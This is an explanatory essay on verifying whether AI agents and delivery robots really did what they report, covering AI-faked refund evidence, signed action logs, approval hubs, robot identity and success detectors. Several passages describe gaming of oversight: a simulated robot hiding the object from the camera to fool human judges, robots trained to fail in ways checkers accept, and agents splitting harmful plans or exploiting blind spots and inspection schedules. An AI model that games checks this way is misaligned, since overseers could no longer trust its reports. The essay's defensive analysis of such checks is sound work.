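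Police in Guangzhou detained another shopper for eight days over a refund of 195 yuan ($27). *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) describes how the shopper bought eight live crabs and claimed that six had arrived dead. The seller, Gao, noticed that the legs in the pictures were unusually stiff. One video showed two males and four females, and another showed three of each. Gao had shipped four of each sex, so either count was possible, but both could not be true of the same six crabs. The police later confirmed that the shopper had made a synthetic video with a phone.

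In Austin, Texas, a DoorDash driver accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted a picture of food at the customer's door. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded the customer, according to *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026). The ban doesn't establish how the driver made the picture, and the customer admitted that such a story would be easy to fake. Small writes that the real door looked nothing like the one in the picture, but The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* says the picture roughly matched the door's glass, the porch tiles and the doormat. If it did, an automatic comparison with an earlier photograph of the door might have accepted the picture.

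Other cases are only suspected:

- A customer said in a TikTok video that UPS had marked his television as delivered with an AI-generated photograph, as Ghosh (2026), in *Did Relle get his TV?*, reports.
- A Dubai café said that a customer had used AI to fake a picture of spilled drinks. The picture seemed to show sago instead of the boba the customer had ordered, and the cups and lettering did not match the café's (as Husain (2026), in *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*, reports).
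- A Los Angeles pizzeria received a picture of a badly burnt pizza. Song (2026), in *AI Refund Scam*, reports that detection software gave a 96% probability that AI had made it. The restaurant's security camera had also filmed the pizza going into its box unburnt, and the restaurant got its money back.

The security footage is better evidence than the 96% figure, which means little without the software's false alarm rate. The footage also counts against the claim no matter how the customer made the picture.

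These reports show that one person with a phone can produce a picture good enough to get a refund, but they don't show how common such fraud is. Contesting the claim is much harder. A lawyer whom 肖 interviewed said that a buyer can easily submit an AI picture, but a seller will struggle to prove that it is one, partly because shopping platforms compress uploads and may lose the original file's information. Compression would also break a camera's signature.

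City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* (2026) describes a seller who spent more than 5,000 yuan contesting a claim for 190.71 yuan, about 26 times the amount at stake. He compared the buyer's photographs with his own shipping footage and concluded that the mouldy durian was not the one he had sent. The buyer could have made the claim without AI by photographing a different durian.

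Some sellers ask buyers to destroy the goods before they get a refund, so that a dishonest buyer cannot keep them. This makes false claims less profitable only if the buyer really destroys the goods. One buyer sent a clothing seller a photograph of a cut-up garment with suspiciously regular zigzag edges and no sign of its original bow or pattern. The buyer withdrew the claim when the seller pointed this out but filed it again the next day, and the platform paid. Li describes a buyer who first sent what looked like an AI-generated video of cut-up shoes, and took the real shoes apart only after the seller insisted.

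Suspicion also hurts honest people. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports an insurance investigator's concern that people are dismissing real footage as fake.

### A signed record tied to a hardware report

Sokolov, who ran the earlier experiment with an emulated security chip, wants to make an agent's own records more trustworthy. In his proposal, posted in June 2026 and revised that summer, the agent's software keeps a signed record of each action, including what the agent did, who or what authorised it, the inputs and tools it used, and the outcome. He compares this record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and adds a hardware report as the equivalent of the sealed flight recorder.

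The hardware report is an ordinary quote from a security chip, except that the chip also signs a hash of the recorded outcome. If the chip is sound and nobody has stolen its key, a successful check shows, as usual, that the report is fresh and the machine loaded approved software. It also shows that the recorded outcome is the one the software gave the chip.

A security chip's hash of a log entry does not show that the logged outcome happened. The hash of "parcel left at door" depends only on the text, so it is equally valid if the parcel is still in the van. The chip measures only the software on its own machine, whereas a flight recorder receives readings from the aircraft's instruments.

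Sokolov's scheme gives each action one of three verdicts on authorisation (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and one of three on the machine (attested, contested or expired). None of the nine combinations would show that, for example, a parcel had arrived. The most useful may be "authorised, contested", which means the agent's record looks fine but the machine was not running the approved software.

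The binding also doesn't prove that the approved model would produce the same outcome from the same inputs. A verifier could repeat the calculation only with the random number generator's state and an identical numerical setup.

If the verifier sends the random number the next morning, the report describes the machine's state that morning, not when it was at the doorstep. A robot with no connection at the doorstep could instead use the time from a synchronised clock or a value that a trusted source changes at regular intervals. The internet standard for attestation allows both, but Sokolov tested only random numbers.

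Sokolov has implemented the binding only in the emulated demonstration. The demonstration used an invented action record and no working agent, and it covered three of the nine verdicts. He says the next step is to use real hardware, a full verifier and an actual model.

### Approval before the action

Another approach is to check the facts before an agent acts. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how institutions control doctors. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source, but nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning.

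In one system, the agent can plan freely but has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. It tells a central program, the hub, which action it wants to take, and the hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects signed statements from the listed sources. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so; otherwise it refuses.

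In one example, an agent may release new software only if the software passed its tests, the tests covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved it, and no reviewer comments or serious security flaws remain unresolved.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept code. The agent can't forge a statement without the source's key, which is an advantage over relying on the agent's own account. But the hub checks only that the source signed the statement, not that it is true. A fact can also change between the check and the action, and an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check.

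For a parcel, a warehouse might confirm that it loaded the right box, and the customer might confirm that doorstep delivery is fine. Both statements would come before the robot set off, so neither would show that the parcel arrived. The hub can also issue a signed receipt after an action, which makes sense when the hub carries out the action itself, as it could with a software release. If the hub only gives a robot permission to drive to a house, it needs evidence from the house before it can confirm the delivery.

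### Which robot did it

In a dispute, the overseer may also need to know which robot acted and what it had permission to do. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, point out that this is hard to establish for a robot that keeps learning, because a hash of its model no longer matches after the first update. The robot can keep the same name through updates, but the name certifies nothing about the robot using it.

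One proposal is to base a robot's identity on a written commitment and use a hash of that document as its public identity. The commitment covers the robot's purpose, prohibited actions, authority, capabilities and memory format, the bodies it may use, who may update it, and how people audit it. The robot can learn new skills within these limits without changing the hash. Expanding its authority or moving it to a new body requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash on a public record.

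A program outside the model classifies each proposed action by its effect and blocks anything the commitment does not allow. If a delivery is disputed, the overseer would be able to see from the resulting history which commitment was in force and who had approved it. This could show more about the delivery than an account name, which somebody might have rented.

Qin and colleagues disclose that they built AEROS, the research system that implements these changes to a robot's identity. They tested the effect-tracing program only in software, and the guarantee depends on the program classifying effects correctly. For physical actions, this brings back the original problem, because the program needs reliable sensors to tell effects apart. For example, the same command to open the gripper has different effects over a doorstep and over a hedge.

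### How robotics researchers check success

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it is easy to check whether a task was done. In a laboratory, researchers can install a motion-capture system, whose cameras surround the robot and track markers on objects to within about a millimetre. These measurements don't depend on the robot's own cameras. But the system covers only the room where it is installed, and it tracks only the markers. If someone moved a parcel's marker to an empty box, the system would record the box's position as the parcel's.

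Human judges are more flexible than automated checks. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven universities compare pairs of robot-control models in more than 600 paired trials, without knowing which model was which. Hiding the names makes it harder to favour a particular developer's model. People can also review recordings afterward. A reviewer with no connection to the developer removes one source of bias, but still sees only what the camera recorded.

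Learned success detectors automate the judgement of whether a robot has completed a task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a video showed a completed task. It handled unfamiliar wording and changes in appearance better than purpose-built detectors did, both in simulation and on real robots. Ordinary videos filmed from a person's point of view were harder for it to judge. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that uses such a detector to test robots around the clock, with results close to those of human evaluators. However, a detector that estimates a robot's average success rate well can still be wrong about a particular attempt.

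Chen and colleagues found that only 3 of 64 benchmarks for AI agents and robots explicitly test whether a system can judge its own success. An overseer therefore has no standard error rate to use and would have to measure one for the task at hand. The researchers recommend reporting how often a success detector accepts failures, how often it rejects successes, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how long it takes.

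Missed failures and wrongly rejected successes both matter. Suppose 2% of deliveries fail, and a detector misjudges 5% of failures and 5% of successes. Out of 10,000 deliveries, it would miss 10 of the 200 failures and reject 490 of the 9,800 successes. Only 28% of the deliveries it rejected would be real failures.

That calculation covers only accidental failures. If developers train a robot to satisfy the detector, the robot may learn to fail in ways that the detector accepts. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated training can reinforce errors that the robot and its checker share. Robots can also learn to fool human judges. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgments of short videos to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

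### Two checks with one camera

Adding a second check may not help much if it uses the same evidence as the first. Stanford Law School gives the example of a robot with a separate safety system that evaluates each action before the robot carries it out. If a pallet blocks their shared camera, the safety system may approve a mistaken action.

Suppose two checks use the same camera, and each wrongly accepts 5% of failed deliveries. If their errors were independent, only 0.25% of failed deliveries would pass both. But if a pallet blocks the camera in 4% of failed deliveries, and both checks accept a delivery when the camera is blocked, at least 4% will pass both, 16 times the independent rate. Adding a third check with the same camera and the same rule would not bring the figure below 4%.

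In general, if each check wrongly accepts a share *p* of failures, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, both accept a share

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two checks each have a 5% chance of missing a fake, the chance that both miss it is 0.25% when the correlation between their errors is 0, about 4% when it is 0.8, and 5% when it is 1, which is no better than a single check.

Using separate cameras to check the pallet helps, but the checks may still make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues list sensors, training data, underlying models and the way systems represent a scene as possible sources of correlated errors. Two AI reviewers from different companies may misread the same odd shadow because they were trained on similar images. Finding out whether this happens requires testing both checks on deliveries with known outcomes and counting how often they fail together.

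A designer can have the check record a result as unknown, instead of successful, when the view is blocked. This would greatly reduce the number of failures the checks accept, but somebody would have to investigate the unresolved cases. Either way, an agent that knows a pallet blocks the view could choose to leave parcels behind it, so the overseer should not rely on average error rates in that case.

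### Staged scenes and surprise visits

Even an unobstructed camera records only what is in front of it. A courier can put a parcel on the right doorstep, photograph it, and take it away again. The photograph would have the correct place and time and consistent shadows, and a signing camera would give it a valid signature. The courier could also use an empty box, so this kind of fake requires only a prop and a little time.

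A second sensor helps most when the prover doesn't control it and it measures something different from the first, at a different time. A doorbell camera could film the courier leaving with the parcel. A scale in a delivery locker could show whether something of the right weight was left there, though it could not distinguish a laptop from a bag of sand. To fool both, the courier would have to leave behind something that looks and weighs the same as the parcel.

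The security camera helped the pizzeria in Los Angeles because the customer could not alter its footage. But it covered only the time until the pizza was in the box. Similar footage would not have settled the dispute in Dubai, since drinks can spill on the way. The pizzeria also controlled the camera, so a delivery company that distrusted it would want further evidence.

Surprise inspections make staging deliveries more expensive. An inspector visits a random sample of reported delivery addresses soon after the reports arrive. The prover can't predict which addresses the inspector will visit, so it has to leave a convincing parcel at every one, which may cost more than making the real deliveries. If 5% of the reports are false and the inspector always recognises a false one, 59 random visits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

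Inspections can also make cheating unprofitable before they catch anyone. If a false report saves the prover an amount *g*, and being caught costs it *L*, cheating loses money on average when the chance of an inspection is greater than

*g*/(*g* + *L*).

If skipping a delivery saves $4 and getting caught costs $96, inspecting just over 4% of deliveries is enough to make skipping unprofitable. This assumes that the prover cares about the penalty. A company that runs a robot probably does, but the AI agent may not respond to the same incentive.

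The visits have to be unpredictable as well as random, because an agent that can read the inspector's calendar could deliver honestly only on inspection days. They also have to be prompt, because a thief may take a parcel that the robot did deliver. An empty doorstep an hour later is weak evidence of a false report, but the overseer would have good reason to investigate a robot whose parcels went missing far more often than other robots' parcels on the same streets.
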